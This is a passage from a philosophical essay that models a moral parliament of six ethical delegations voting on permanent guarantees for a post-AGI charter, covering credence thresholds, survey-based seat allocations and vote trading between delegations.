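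Rights-based delegates give the material minimum a −1 because they object to permanently forcing some people to pay for others, however welcome the result. Essential Scholars (2023) quotes Nozick's remark that "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". Nozick reasons that if the state takes the product of five hours' work, it has in effect taken the five hours, and that anyone entitled to do this has become a part-owner of the worker. On this view, a permanent guarantee would make that part-ownership permanent.

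One reason to keep the score close to zero is that if machines do nearly all the work, a tax might fall mostly on income that nobody laboured for, which weakens the comparison with forced labour. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that the objection that such a guarantee is socialist would have much force, since almost everyone seems to accept safety nets when they are cheap enough. Nozick himself accepts a condition, adapted from John Locke, that people who acquire unowned resources must compensate anyone left worse off overall as a result. He thought that market economies easily meet this condition, but if a few owners claimed most of the solar system, others might have a case for compensation.

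Kant thought that a government may require the wealthy to support people who cannot meet their most basic needs, so a Kantian would probably score the material minimum +1 instead of −1. The row would still add up to ten. The rights-based delegation therefore opposes the guarantee only if its members follow Nozick more than Kant on this point.

Kant's influence is clearer in the cautious +1 for digital-mind standing. In *On Moral Principles*, Kant attributes a will only to rational beings, because only they can act according to principles. That does not exclude a rational machine. But the charter protects sentient systems whether or not they can reason about principles, so it covers some minds that a Kantian would not count and may miss others that a Kantian would. The suffering ban gets 0 for a similar reason. Kantians do not traditionally give animals rights, and a being that does not exist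 yet has no rights for its creator to violate. Human survival gets only +1 because the guarantee protects people from being killed but might also lead a government to compel them to have children. The delegates abstain on human final authority because a human ruler can violate rights as easily as a machine can.

### Enough for everyone, or the highest achievements

Harry Frankfurt set out the sufficientarian view in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that morality is concerned with whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. On this view, someone without food or shelter has a serious complaint however much others have, but a billionaire who envies a richer billionaire has none.

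The material minimum is the closest of the seven guarantees to the theory itself, so the delegation gives it half of its points. It divides the other half, one point each, among guarantees that protect other parts of a decent life. A person doesn't have enough if she is dead, if someone else controls her thoughts, if she lives in extreme suffering, or if she is trapped in a community that mistreats her. Human final authority gets a point as insurance. Once people's labour is no longer needed, they can't defend their income by withholding it, and political control may be the only leverage they have left.

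Sufficientarians have trouble saying how much is enough, and the charter's phrase "decent life" doesn't settle the question. Using a threshold can also produce strange results. Suppose that 100 units of resources are enough, and a government can either lift one person from 99 to 100 or lift a thousand people from 10 to 90. If its only aim is to increase the number of people who have enough, it must help the one person. Most sufficientarians would avoid this by giving more weight to those furthest below the line. A guarantee that covers every person removes the need to choose, provided there are enough resources to honour it, which is one reason the theory fits a very rich future so well.

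The 0 for digital-mind standing depends on whose sufficiency counts. Frankfurt was writing about people, and it is hard to say what "enough" would be for a mind that someone can copy a million times. A sufficientarian who applied the theory to all sentient beings would give digital-mind standing +2. She could take the two points from the material minimum, which would seem less complete to her because it covers only humans.

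Perfectionists believe that a good life, and a good society, is one in which people develop what is best in them through knowledge, art, friendship and difficult achievements. Pleasure and comfort matter less. Friedrich Nietzsche's *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874) contains an extreme version, in which humanity's task is to keep producing great individuals. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), defends a more egalitarian version that counts the development of everyone's abilities.

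Perfectionists give human survival +3 because the achievements they prize most belong to human traditions that would end with humanity. They give human final authority +2 because governing exercises judgement, and if machines looked after humans perfectly, humans might be content while letting most of their abilities waste away. Mental integrity gets +1 because an achievement should be a person's own.

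Perfectionist delegates give the material minimum −2 because resources used to make every life decent cannot go to the most ambitious projects, and a permanent guarantee would always put decency first. They also suspect that complete security makes people less inclined to attempt anything hard. Neither reason is very strong after AGI. Giving everyone a decent life might take only a tiny share of the available resources. And if machines can do all paid work better, a person without a guaranteed income might be unable to earn one, so the lack of a guarantee would leave her destitute without spurring her to achieve anything. There is also little historical support for the worry about security, since many people, including Charles Darwin, did great work while living on private money. A perfectionist of Hurka's kind could reasonably reverse the score to +2, arguing that people need food, leisure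 and education before they can develop their abilities.

The delegation gives two provisions −1 because it is reluctant to rule things out for ever. An unconditional right to leave could make some great undertakings, from monasteries to very long scientific projects, harder to sustain, because they depend on members who cannot easily go when the work becomes tedious. The absolute suffering ban might prevent the creation of someone whose life would contain both terrible pain and extraordinary achievement. Both objections rest on unusual cases, so they carry little weight. The delegation abstains on protecting digital minds because, although they too could achieve a great deal, the charter would protect them for being sentient rather than for being accomplished.

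### Taking humanity's side

Bernard Williams defended a special loyalty to human beings in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who take charge of Earth and conclude that the world would be better without us. Someone who asked only which outcome was impartially best might have to agree with them. Williams thought the proper question would then be whose side you are on. The human-centred delegates need not think that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe, any more than parents need think that their children are the best in the world. The preamble to Cotton-Barratt's twelve principles likewise disclaims any superiority over all possible minds.

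These delegates give human final authority +3, while the total utilitarians give it −3. They rate it above survival because humans who keep the final say can refuse whatever threatens their existence, while humans who merely survive might live as the aliens' pets. They give −2 to digital-mind standing, since it would create a class of beings whose claims could compete with human ones. They give −1 to the suffering ban. They disapprove of cruelty, but the ban would also cover animals and digital minds, and no human need, such as medical research, could ever justify an exception. A material minimum and mental integrity for every person get +1 each. The right to leave gets 0 because the theory is about the standing of humans as a group, not about conflicts between a community and a person who wants to leave it.

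Another human-centred person might score digital-mind standing differently. Salib and Goldstein favour AI rights for the sake of human safety, partly because trade produces enormous value over time while violence destroys it, so an AI system able to trade on secure terms would have more to lose from a conflict. They regard basic private-law rights as a prerequisite for imposing legal duties on AI systems, though not as a cure for every danger. Someone who accepted their argument could change the score from −2 to +2.

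The argument fits the charter imperfectly. Salib and Goldstein define AGI by what a system can do, such as carrying out complex plans over long periods, and say that the term does not imply consciousness, whereas the charter protects only systems that a tribunal has judged sentient. It would give full protection to a harmless sentient system and none to a dangerous unconscious one. A human-centred delegate who wanted peaceful trade with powerful machines might therefore prefer a different guarantee and score this one nearer to zero.

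### Turning duties into numbers

A score of +4 for mental integrity suggests that protecting people's minds has a limited value that enough of something else could outweigh. Many deontologists would reject this, because they believe some kinds of act are wrong even when every alternative would have worse consequences. Kant wrote that humanity is beyond price. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that even speaking of the "value" of humanity is misleading. In his account, dignity is a status that determines how others must treat a person, so there is no quantity to enter in a table.

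One response is to use infinite numbers. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* adopts a model in which an absolutely forbidden act scores minus infinity, an absolutely required one scores plus infinity, and everything else has a finite score. This captures the idea that no amount of benefit can justify a forbidden act. But a delegation with a budget of ten points can't assign an infinite score. And if mental integrity and the right to leave both concerned absolute duties, both scores would be infinite, and the difference between +4 and +3 would disappear.

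Tarsney shows that a deontologist can make decisions under uncertainty without giving duties finite scores. In his example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If he did, the game is worth minus infinity and painting is worth plus infinity. Suppose the chance that he promised is exactly 50%. Painting is then certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Each has a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only painting can be worth more. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint. If the chance of a promise were only 40%, the game would be more likely than painting to be worth at least 20, and this argument would no longer apply.

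A rights-based delegate could use the same reasoning to decide how to vote. If abstaining is certainly permissible, and she thinks it at least 50% likely that voting for permanent taxation is forbidden, she should not vote for it. But she can't use this reasoning to decide how many points the material minimum should get, or what she should accept in exchange for it.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, has a more basic objection to scoring. He argues that multiplying values by probabilities belongs to theories that aim to bring about good states of affairs, whereas the deontological rules he defends apply to acts, so "do not kill" does not mean "bring about as few killings as possible". Such rules are hard to apply to risk, because nothing is permissible if any risk of killing makes an act wrong, and everything is permissible if only certainty does. Tenenbaum answers that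 risk changes what kind of act someone is performing. Driving a truck blindly across farmland where children often play is a different act from crossing the same land at harvest time, when the children have to stay away. A driver carrying food for a famine may be required to make the harvest-time crossing, even though he is not allowed to make the other one.

This is a problem for the rights-based row, because a guarantee is meant to bring about a state of affairs. A duty not to alter people's minds limits what each delegate may do herself, but it doesn't determine how much she should value a law that stops other people from doing it. She can support the law as long as enforcing it violates nobody's rights. But the +4 implies that she wants fewer violations, which is close to the kind of goal Nozick distinguished from rights.

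Not all deontologists object to numerical scores. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of simple decision theory should not put them off. Deontologists who believe that a right can give way when the stakes are high enough already accept that duties vary in strength, and finite scores could represent this. Tarsney replies that this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. Rethink Priorities scores its Kantian as someone who cares only about justice and equity and is highly averse to risk, but admits that deontologists may think in terms of what is permissible rather than what is valuable.

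A deontologist who is willing to rank the guarantees may still be unable to say how far apart they are. Some theories don't give a complete ranking, as MacAskill and colleagues point out, because they treat certain options as incomparable. The rights-based delegates might be sure only that mental integrity comes first and the right to leave second. Scores of +5 and +2 would fit that order as well as +4 and +3, with the rest of the row unchanged and the total still ten. The choice doesn't affect a simple vote, because the signs are the same, but it does affect which trades the delegates would accept. Delegates who regard a duty as absolute may refuse to trade it at all.

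## Which guarantees pass without trading, and at what credences

In a sincere vote, each delegate judges every guarantee on its merits and makes no deals, so her vote depends only on the sign of her delegation's score. A guarantee passes if at least 67 of the 100 delegates vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote.

This two-thirds rule is strict because a permanent mistake would be hard to undo. It also stops a delegation with a bare majority from passing guarantees alone. Newberry and Ord point out that when the option with the most votes wins, a group with more than half the votes is a dictator. Under the two-thirds rule, a delegation needs 67 seats to pass a guarantee alone, although 34 are enough to block one.

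### Three spreads of credence

| Profile | T | N | K | S | V | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Utilitarian-heavy | 50 | 17 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Human-centred | 10 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 35 |

The letters stand for the total utilitarian (T), suffering-focused (N), rights-based (K), sufficientarian (S), perfectionist (V) and human-centred (H) delegations. The balanced and human-centred profiles are invented. The balanced profile could belong to someone who takes all six theories seriously and gives none more than a quarter of her credence, and the human-centred profile to someone who leans towards putting humans first.

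The utilitarian-heavy profile is loosely based on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. According to Rethink Priorities, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with some other form of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology and 9.5% with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, so N gets 17 seats and T gets the other 50. The rest of the conversion is cruder. S gets the seats of the other consequentialists, who need not be sufficientarians, and H gets the seats of people who answered "other", though nothing suggests that they put humanity first.

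### The count

Human survival, mental integrity and the material minimum all pass in the balanced profile. Human survival gets 90 votes, because only the ten suffering-focused delegates oppose it. Mental integrity also gets 90, with the same ten abstaining. The material minimum gets 70 votes (25 from T, 10 from N, 15 from S and 20 from H), and the 30 rights-based and perfectionist delegates vote against it.

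The other four fail. Digital-mind standing gets 55 votes (25 from T, 10 from N and 20 from K), and human final authority gets 45 (15 from S, 10 from V and 20 from H). The right to leave gets 35 (20 from the rights-based delegates and 15 from the sufficientarian ones). The suffering ban gets 25 (10 from N and 15 from S), and 55 delegates vote against it.

| Guarantee | Balanced | Utilitarian-heavy | Human-centred |
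|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | **90**–10–0 | **83**–17–0 | **95**–5–0 |
| Mental integrity | **90**–0–10 | **83**–0–17 | **95**–0–5 |
| Material minimum | **70**–30–0 | **88**–12–0 | **70**–30–0 |
| Digital-mind standing | 55–20–25 | **71**–9–20 | 35–35–30 |
| Human final authority | 45–25–30 | 29–50–21 | 65–10–25 |
| Right to leave | 35–10–55 | 16–8–76 | 40–10–50 |
| Suffering ban | 25–55–20 | 29–67–4 | 25–55–20 |

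Each entry gives the votes for, votes against and abstentions, with bold type where the guarantee passes. The same three guarantees pass in every profile. Digital-mind standing also passes in the utilitarian-heavy profile, where T and N together have 67 seats, enough to pass anything they both support. Human final authority falls two votes short in the human-centred profile, although only ten delegates oppose it.

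If a guarantee needed only more yes votes than no votes, every guarantee except the suffering ban would pass in the balanced profile. But in the utilitarian-heavy profile, the right to leave would become permanent with 16 yes votes and 76 delegates abstaining. That is a good reason to count abstentions when the decision is irreversible. The drawback is that a guarantee can fail with hardly anyone against it, as the right to leave does in all three profiles. Ordinary law could still protect that right if the charter left it out.

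Digital-mind standing and human final authority cannot both pass in a sincere vote with these scores. T, N and K vote for the first, while S, V and H vote for the second, so the two totals always add up to 100. If one reaches 67, the other has at most 33. This holds even if the delegates see no conflict between the two texts.

The sincere vote satisfies the principle that *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls Proportional Say: a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. The paper also discusses Arrow's theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no deterministic voting system except a dictatorship can meet certain attractive conditions. The theorem doesn't apply here because the delegates vote yes or no on one guarantee at a time. Voting this way also means that a delegate can't make her vote on one guarantee depend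 on whether another passes, as suffering-focused delegates might want to do with human survival and the suffering ban.

### How far a credence must move to change the result

Readers whose credences match none of the three profiles can still use the two-thirds rule to test a guarantee. A guarantee passes if the delegations that would not vote for it have at most 33 seats in total. The last column below starts from the balanced profile and raises one credence while shrinking the other five in proportion. Entries for guarantees that start below 67 votes are rounded up to the next whole percentage point.

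| Guarantee | Passes if credence in these theories totals at most 33% | Starting from the balanced profile |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival | N | Fails once N exceeds 33% |
| Mental integrity | N | Fails once N exceeds 33% |
| Material minimum | K, V | Fails once K exceeds about 23%, or V about 14% |
| Digital-mind standing | S, V, H | Passes at N 34%, K 42% or T 45% |
| Human final authority | T, N, K | Passes at V 46%, S 49% or H 52% |
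| Right to leave | T, N, V, H | Passes at S 57% or K 60% |
| Suffering ban | T, K, V, H | Passes at N 61% or S 63% |

To see where these figures come from, take digital-mind standing and let the total utilitarian credence rise. At the start, 45 delegates do not vote for the guarantee (15 from S, 10 from V and 20 from H). They have to shrink to 33, which is 73.3% of their original number. Since every delegation except T shrinks in the same proportion, the 75 delegates outside T must fall to 73.3% of 75, or 55. That leaves 45 seats for T. As a formula:

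credence needed = 100 − 33 × (100 − starting credence) ÷ (delegates not voting yes at the start)

For human final authority and H, this gives 100 − 33 × 80 ÷ 55 = 52.

Of the three guarantees that pass, the material minimum has the least secure majority. Four more points of credence in perfectionism would defeat it. Human survival and mental integrity are much safer, since N would have to more than triple to defeat them. At N 33%, the parliament adopts all three, but at 34% it drops survival and mental integrity and adopts digital-mind standing. Any fixed threshold can make the outcome depend on such a small change in credence, which is uncomfortable when the decision is permanent.

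Perfectionists can carry human final authority at 46%, while the human-centred delegates, who care about it most, need 52%, because the two delegations start at different sizes. In both cases the other delegations must shrink by 40%. Perfectionism starts with ten seats, so it has to gain 36 points, while H starts with 20 and has to gain 32. H needs a smaller share in the human-centred profile, where S already has 20 seats and votes for human final authority. There, a rise in H from 35% to 39% would be enough.

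A high credence in one theory can also remove guarantees. With K at 60%, the right to leave and digital-mind standing both pass, but the material minimum fails with 35 votes. With N at 61%, the suffering ban passes, but human survival fails with 39. Raising T, S or H removes none, because those delegations support all three guarantees that pass in the balanced profile. With S at 63%, the parliament adopts every guarantee except digital-mind standing, because the sufficientarians support the other six.

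### Changing a score instead of a credence

A delegation that changes its mind about one guarantee can affect the result more than a large shift in credence. If all 25 total utilitarians in the balanced profile came to worry more about AI systems seizing power than about humans misusing the final say, the guarantee of human final authority would pass with 70 votes. In the human-centred profile, it would pass if two of the ten total utilitarians changed their minds in this way.

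Digital-mind standing is just as sensitive. Salib and Goldstein's argument that some AI rights would make humans safer might persuade the human-centred delegates, which would raise the total from 55 to 75 in the balanced profile and from 35 to 70 in the human-centred one. If the sufficientarians thought that every sentient being should have enough, the total in the balanced profile would reach 70 even without the human-centred delegates. If the total utilitarians changed their vote on human final authority as well, both rival guarantees could pass.

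Softening an objection to neutrality adds no votes. If the suffering-focused delegates moved from −3 to 0 on human survival, they would abstain, and the guarantee would still get 90 votes. But both delegations that oppose the material minimum could plausibly switch to supporting it. Rights-based delegates who followed Kant on poverty would raise its total in the balanced profile to 90, and perfectionists who followed Hurka would raise it to 80. Its narrow majority is therefore less worrying than the turning points suggest.

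### Splitting a theory into variants

Utilitarians disagree about many things, such as whether welfare consists of pleasure or satisfied desires. Listing each version of utilitarianism separately might give utilitarians more or less power in a parliament.

Splitting a theory can change the result under the rule of following one's favourite theory, as it did for the person who had to act on egoism despite 90% credence in utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, propose that two theories count as one only if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Tracy, who must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is shared more equally. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people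 who are worse off. Because she isn't sure how much more they matter, her credence in prioritarianism is split evenly among 98 versions, with 1% in each. All 98 favour the more equal option, but they count as separate theories because they could disagree in some rare case. Tracy therefore has to choose the larger total benefit, as utilitarianism recommends.

A vote avoids the problem because relabeling the delegates doesn't change how their votes add up. Tracy's parliament would choose the more equal option by 98 votes to 2. In the balanced profile, suppose the 25 total utilitarians are replaced with 13 who value pleasure and 12 who value satisfied desires. Every total stays the same if they all vote as before, but if the two groups disagree about a guarantee, the totals change, as they should, because the single label had concealed a real disagreement.

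The argument assumes that splitting a theory leaves its total credence unchanged, an assumption that is easy to violate when choosing credences. Someone with no idea which of the six theories is right might give each of them one sixth. Four of the six support the material minimum, so it gets 66.7% of the votes, just short of the 67% needed. If she lists two versions of total utilitarianism and gives each of the seven theories one seventh, five of the seven support the guarantee, and it passes with 71%. Her credence in total utilitarianism has risen from 17% to 29%, though she has learned nothing about ethics.

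Merging theories can also distort the result if their delegates vote as a party. Suppose T and N formed a single utilitarian party in the utilitarian-heavy profile, and all its delegates voted with the party's majority. The 17 suffering-focused delegates would have to vote for human survival, raising its support from 83 votes to 100, and against the suffering ban, lowering its support from 29 to 12. Newberry and Ord avoid this by letting delegates vote as individuals.

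### What surveys of philosophers can tell us

The turning points would be more useful with a principled way to choose the credences. Philosophers' opinions are an obvious source, since philosophers have thought about moral theories more than most people. *PhilPapers' Survey Results* reports a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, of whom 1,741 answered the question about normative ethics. Of those, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism, but they could choose more than one. 25% endorsed only virtue ethics, 20% only deontology and 21% only consequentialism, and the remaining 34% combined several views or gave another answer.

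These categories don't match the six delegations, since the question left out sufficientarian and human-centred views and grouped all consequentialists together. We can still use the numbers to build a rough parliament. If we leave out the 34% and scale up the rest, virtue ethics gets 38 seats, consequentialism 32 and deontology 30. If these seats go to the perfectionist, total utilitarian and rights-based delegations respectively, human survival and mental integrity pass unanimously. Digital-mind standing narrowly fails with 62 votes, and the material minimum gets only 32.

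That last figure reflects the conversion more than philosophers' views. Virtue ethicists care about good character, which doesn't commit them to the perfectionists' objection that a guaranteed income would take resources from great projects. The deontologists may not share Nozick's objection to taxation either. On the survey's question about political philosophy, 44% of respondents favoured egalitarianism and only 13% libertarianism. If the virtue ethicists supported the material minimum and the deontologists still opposed it, it would pass with 70 votes.

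Some of the survey's narrower questions bear more directly on the guarantees. In environmental ethics, 42% leaned towards an anthropocentric view, on which nature matters only for the sake of humans, and 51% leaned against it. This suggests that 20 seats for the human-centred delegation may be too few, although a person can think that a forest has no value of its own without wanting humans to rule over digital minds. Even if H had 42 seats and the other delegations shrank in proportion, human final authority would get only 60 votes. On future AI systems, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some will be conscious, and 27% leaned the other way. These answers are relevant to how often digital-mind standing would apply, but they don't show what the philosophers think people would owe to such systems.

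### Surveys of other people

The survey behind the utilitarian-heavy profile has different weaknesses. Its 2,513 respondents were mostly male, white and in their twenties or thirties (Dullaghan 2019, *EA Survey 2019 Series*). The sample was not random, and it favoured people who follow effective altruist media. Respondents chose their moral view from a preset list, and when a reader asked what the labels meant, Dullaghan declined to say how respondents had understood them. Rethink Priorities adds that such surveys don't capture uncertainty within individuals. If 67% of people call themselves utilitarians, each of them might be almost certain of utilitarianism or only slightly prefer it to the alternatives.

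A more basic problem with surveying the general public is that most people may not have a moral theory. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a work on the psychology of utilitarian thinking, finds little reason to think that lay people use explicit ethical theories when they make moral judgements, although their tendencies may resemble one theory more than another. Inferring theories from people's choices is also risky. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* argues that people who choose to maximise wellbeing unusually often in moral dilemmas are unlikely to be utilitarians. They might believe in a duty not to harm others but think it gives way more easily than most people believe. Many deontologists would accept killing one innocent person to save a thousand. A researcher who counted these people as total utilitarians would give T seats that belong to K, and the two delegations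 vote differently on the material minimum, the right to leave, the suffering ban and human final authority.

One way around this is to infer people's moral views from their choices, so that they don't have to name a theory. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, redefine credence in a theory as the share of the population that holds it. They offer people a series of choices and fit a statistical model that sorts the population into a few groups with similar preferences and estimates each group's size and how much its members value each option. Researchers could do the same for the charter by asking people to choose between sets of guarantees. The groups might not correspond to any of the six theories, which would be awkward if the parliament is meant to represent theories rather than people. Treating a group's size as the probability that its members are right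 would still require a further assumption.

Whose views a parliament represents can matter as much as the method. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked the public and AI researchers whether developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed, while 17% of AI researchers agreed and 59% disagreed. A parliament representing the public could therefore reach quite different decisions about digital minds from one representing AI researchers.

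Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, object that people usually give their moral preferences about simplified dilemmas, so the resulting credences may not suit a real situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of scarce insulin. A utilitarian calculation favours the insulin if the blockade will last, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict that reliably. Szabo and Modgil would therefore reduce the weight of utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, even if most people surveyed preferred utilitarianism.

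This argument might count against the total utilitarian delegation, because the effects of a guarantee over centuries are very hard to predict. But Szabo and Modgil also say that fixed moral rules deserve less weight in novel situations, and the world after AGI would be full of those, so the rights-based delegates would lose seats too. A simpler objection to using the method here is that whether utilitarianism is correct doesn't depend on how well anyone can forecast. A utilitarian who is unsure what a guarantee will do can allow for that in her score without changing her credence in utilitarianism.

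Varying the weights from option to option can also select an option that every theory scores lower, as Szabo and Modgil acknowledge. Suppose one theory gives option A 10 points and option B 9, and another gives A 2 points and B 1. Both score A higher. But if the first theory has a weight of 10% when judging A and 50% when judging B, the averages are 2.8 for A and 5 for B, so B wins. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and think it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. It would be hard to defend including a guarantee in a permanent charter if every theory scored leaving it out higher.

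### Relying on one's own judgement

In the original version of the moral parliament, the credences belong to one person, who decides how likely she finds each theory and can use surveys to inform that decision. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) distinguishes moral uncertainty from peer disagreement, the question of how a person should respond when others disagree with her. If she thinks that philosophers are at least as likely as she is to be right, she has some reason to move towards their views.

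Even a modest shift toward philosophers' opinions could change the charter. Suppose someone with the balanced profile treats virtue ethics as a form of perfectionism, and gives equal weight to her own 10% credence in perfectionism and the 25% of philosophers who endorsed virtue ethics alone. Her credence rises to 17.5%, and the material minimum fails with 64 votes. She would therefore have to think hard about whether virtue ethics really is a form of perfectionism.

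She doesn't need exact credences for every theory, however. Whether human survival and mental integrity pass depends only on whether her credence in suffering-focused ethics is above 33%, which most people could probably judge with some confidence. The material minimum depends on her combined credence in the rights-based and perfectionist theories. In the balanced profile this is 30%, which is too close to the limit for anyone to tell by introspection which side they are on.

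## Vote trading: which guarantees pass only through a deal

In the balanced profile, the right to leave fails although only ten delegates oppose it. Another 55 are indifferent and abstain. They would lose nothing by voting for it, and the delegates who want it would have good reason to offer them something in return. In such a vote trade, a delegate votes for something she opposes or doesn't care about in exchange for votes she wants. Trades can raise the number of guarantees in the balanced charter from three to six. Bargaining also lets delegates threaten each other, and threats can be hard to distinguish from trades.

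### Trade between people who disagree about ethics

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat mostly out of convenience. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important, so both think the deal improves the world.

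Even opponents can trade. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The two donations would roughly cancel out. If they both think well of Oxfam, a charity that fights poverty, they can agree to send it the whole $2,000 instead.

According to Ord, the best-known practical cases involve votes. An independent senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most. In a chapter called *Simple Majority Voting*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock saw an ethical case for some vote trading. A minority can change a result by trading only if it cares enough to give up votes on other issues, so trading lets a minority that cares strongly prevail over a majority that hardly minds.

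### A deal that adds three guarantees

The total utilitarian, suffering-focused, rights-based and sufficientarian delegations have 70 seats in the balanced profile, three more than they need, so they could pass the suffering ban, digital-mind standing and the right to leave if they agreed to vote together for all three.

| Delegation | Seats | Suffering ban | Digital-mind standing | Right to leave | Total |
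|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian (T) | 25 | −1 | +2 | 0 | **+1** |
| Suffering-focused (N) | 10 | +5 | +1 | 0 | **+6** |
| Rights-based (K) | 20 | 0 | +1 | +3 | **+4** |
| Sufficientarian (S) | 15 | +1 | 0 | +1 | **+2** |
| Perfectionist (V) | 10 | −1 | 0 | −1 | **−2** |
| Human-centred (H) | 20 | −1 | −2 | 0 | **−3** |

Each of the three guarantees gets 70 votes. Human survival, mental integrity and the material minimum pass as before, so the charter now contains every guarantee except human final authority.

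The deal requires little sacrifice from the four delegations that make it. Each votes on three guarantees, for a total of twelve decisions. In seven of these, the delegation votes for a guarantee it already wants, and in four it votes for one it doesn't care about. In the remaining decision, the total utilitarians support the ban against their own judgement.

The perfectionists and the human-centred delegates lose from the deal and did not agree to it. Points in different rows are not comparable, so the deal can't be defended by adding up the last column and saying that 13 points of gain outweigh 5 points of loss. A milder defence is that the losers have 30 seats, and 30 delegates also oppose the material minimum in a sincere vote. If the two-thirds rule is an acceptable way to override 30 delegates there, it is hard to see why it isn't here. One possible answer is that the supporters of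 the material minimum all believe in it, while 20 of the 70 votes for the ban come from delegates who don't care about the ban and another 25 from delegates who oppose it.

### Why the parliament has to bundle the votes

Suppose the parliament votes on digital-mind standing first and the suffering ban last. Once digital-mind standing has passed, the total utilitarians have everything they wanted from the deal. If they then vote against the ban, it gets 45 votes and fails. Their gain rises from 1 point to 2, and the suffering-focused delegates' gain falls from 6 to 1.

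The total utilitarians might even feel obliged to break their promise. Ord points out that if nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping it would be wrong. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to break a promise makes a better trading partner. The rights-based delegates could therefore win trust more easily than the total utilitarians, even though they accept stricter limits on what they may do.

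Real legislators have some protection against broken promises. After each recorded vote they can see whether a partner kept the bargain, as *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) observes, and they usually need each other again on the next bill. Delegates to a permanent charter can also see who cheated, but they may never have another vote in which to retaliate.

Voting on the ban first would help, because the total utilitarians would have to make their sacrifice before they received anything. The others would sacrifice nothing by keeping their promises, but they would also have no reward for doing so once the ban had passed. The sufficientarians, for example, would be giving 15 votes to digital-mind standing with nothing left to gain, and that guarantee would fail if just four of them withheld their votes.

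A safer solution is to put all three guarantees into one motion. The total utilitarians then gain 1 point if it passes and nothing if it fails, so they vote yes, and no delegation has to trust another. But this gives power to whoever writes the motion. A motion with only digital-mind standing and the right to leave would also benefit all four delegations, giving the total utilitarians 2 points, the suffering-focused delegates 1, the rights-based delegates 4 and the sufficientarian delegates 1. The total utilitarians would prefer this shorter motion, the suffering-focused and sufficientarian delegates would prefer the longer one, and the rights-based delegates would be equally happy with either.

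### Delegates who refuse to lend a vote

The suffering ban needs the votes of the 20 rights-based delegates, who score it at 0. If they refuse to vote for a guarantee merely because other people want it, the ban gets 50 votes and fails. The other two guarantees can still pass, because the rights-based delegates support both on the merits and the other delegations can supply the remaining votes.

Ord argues that people whose moral theory forbids certain acts can still trade unless their side of the bargain requires such an act, and voting for the ban violates nobody's rights. A rights-based delegate could still object that a vote is a public statement of what she thinks is right, so casting it as a favour is a kind of lie. Her objection would be stronger if the others asked her to vote for the material minimum, which followers of Nozick see as permanent forced labour.

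She may lose nothing by refusing. She still gets digital-mind standing and the right to leave, worth 4 points, while the suffering-focused delegates lose 5. They might retaliate by withholding their ten votes from the right to leave, which would reduce its total to 60. But the human-centred delegates don't care about that guarantee either, and their 20 votes could raise the total to 80.

If the sufficientarians refused instead, they would do more damage. Without their 15 votes, digital-mind standing fails, so the total utilitarians have no reason to support the ban, which then fails too, and only the right to leave survives. The damage from a refusal depends largely on whether anyone else can supply the missing votes, and has little to do with how good the scruples behind it are.

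### When another delegation makes a better offer

In the human-centred profile, human final authority gets 65 votes, two short of passing. The five suffering-focused delegates are indifferent to it, so they could vote for it in return for support for the suffering ban. They and the sufficientarian, perfectionist and human-centred delegates together hold 70 seats, enough to pass both guarantees, and all four delegations would gain.

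The rights-based delegates are also indifferent to human final authority, so they can make a similar offer in return for the right to leave.

| Delegation | Seats | Human final authority and the suffering ban | Human final authority and the right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 | −4 | −3 |
| N | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| K | 20 | 0 | +3 |
| S | 20 | +2 | +2 |
| V | 10 | +1 | +1 |
| H | 35 | +2 | +3 |

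The human-centred delegates choose the second deal because the first would make them accept a ban they dislike, while they lose nothing by accepting the right to leave. Human final authority passes with 85 votes and the right to leave with 75. The suffering-focused delegates get nothing, although their five votes would have been enough.

The total utilitarians lose 3 points and would give up a lot to prevent this. They could block human final authority if the suffering-focused and rights-based delegates also withheld their votes, since the three groups hold 35 seats together, but they have nothing to offer the other two. No guarantee can get more than 65 votes without the human-centred delegates, so they can veto the whole charter and choose their partners.

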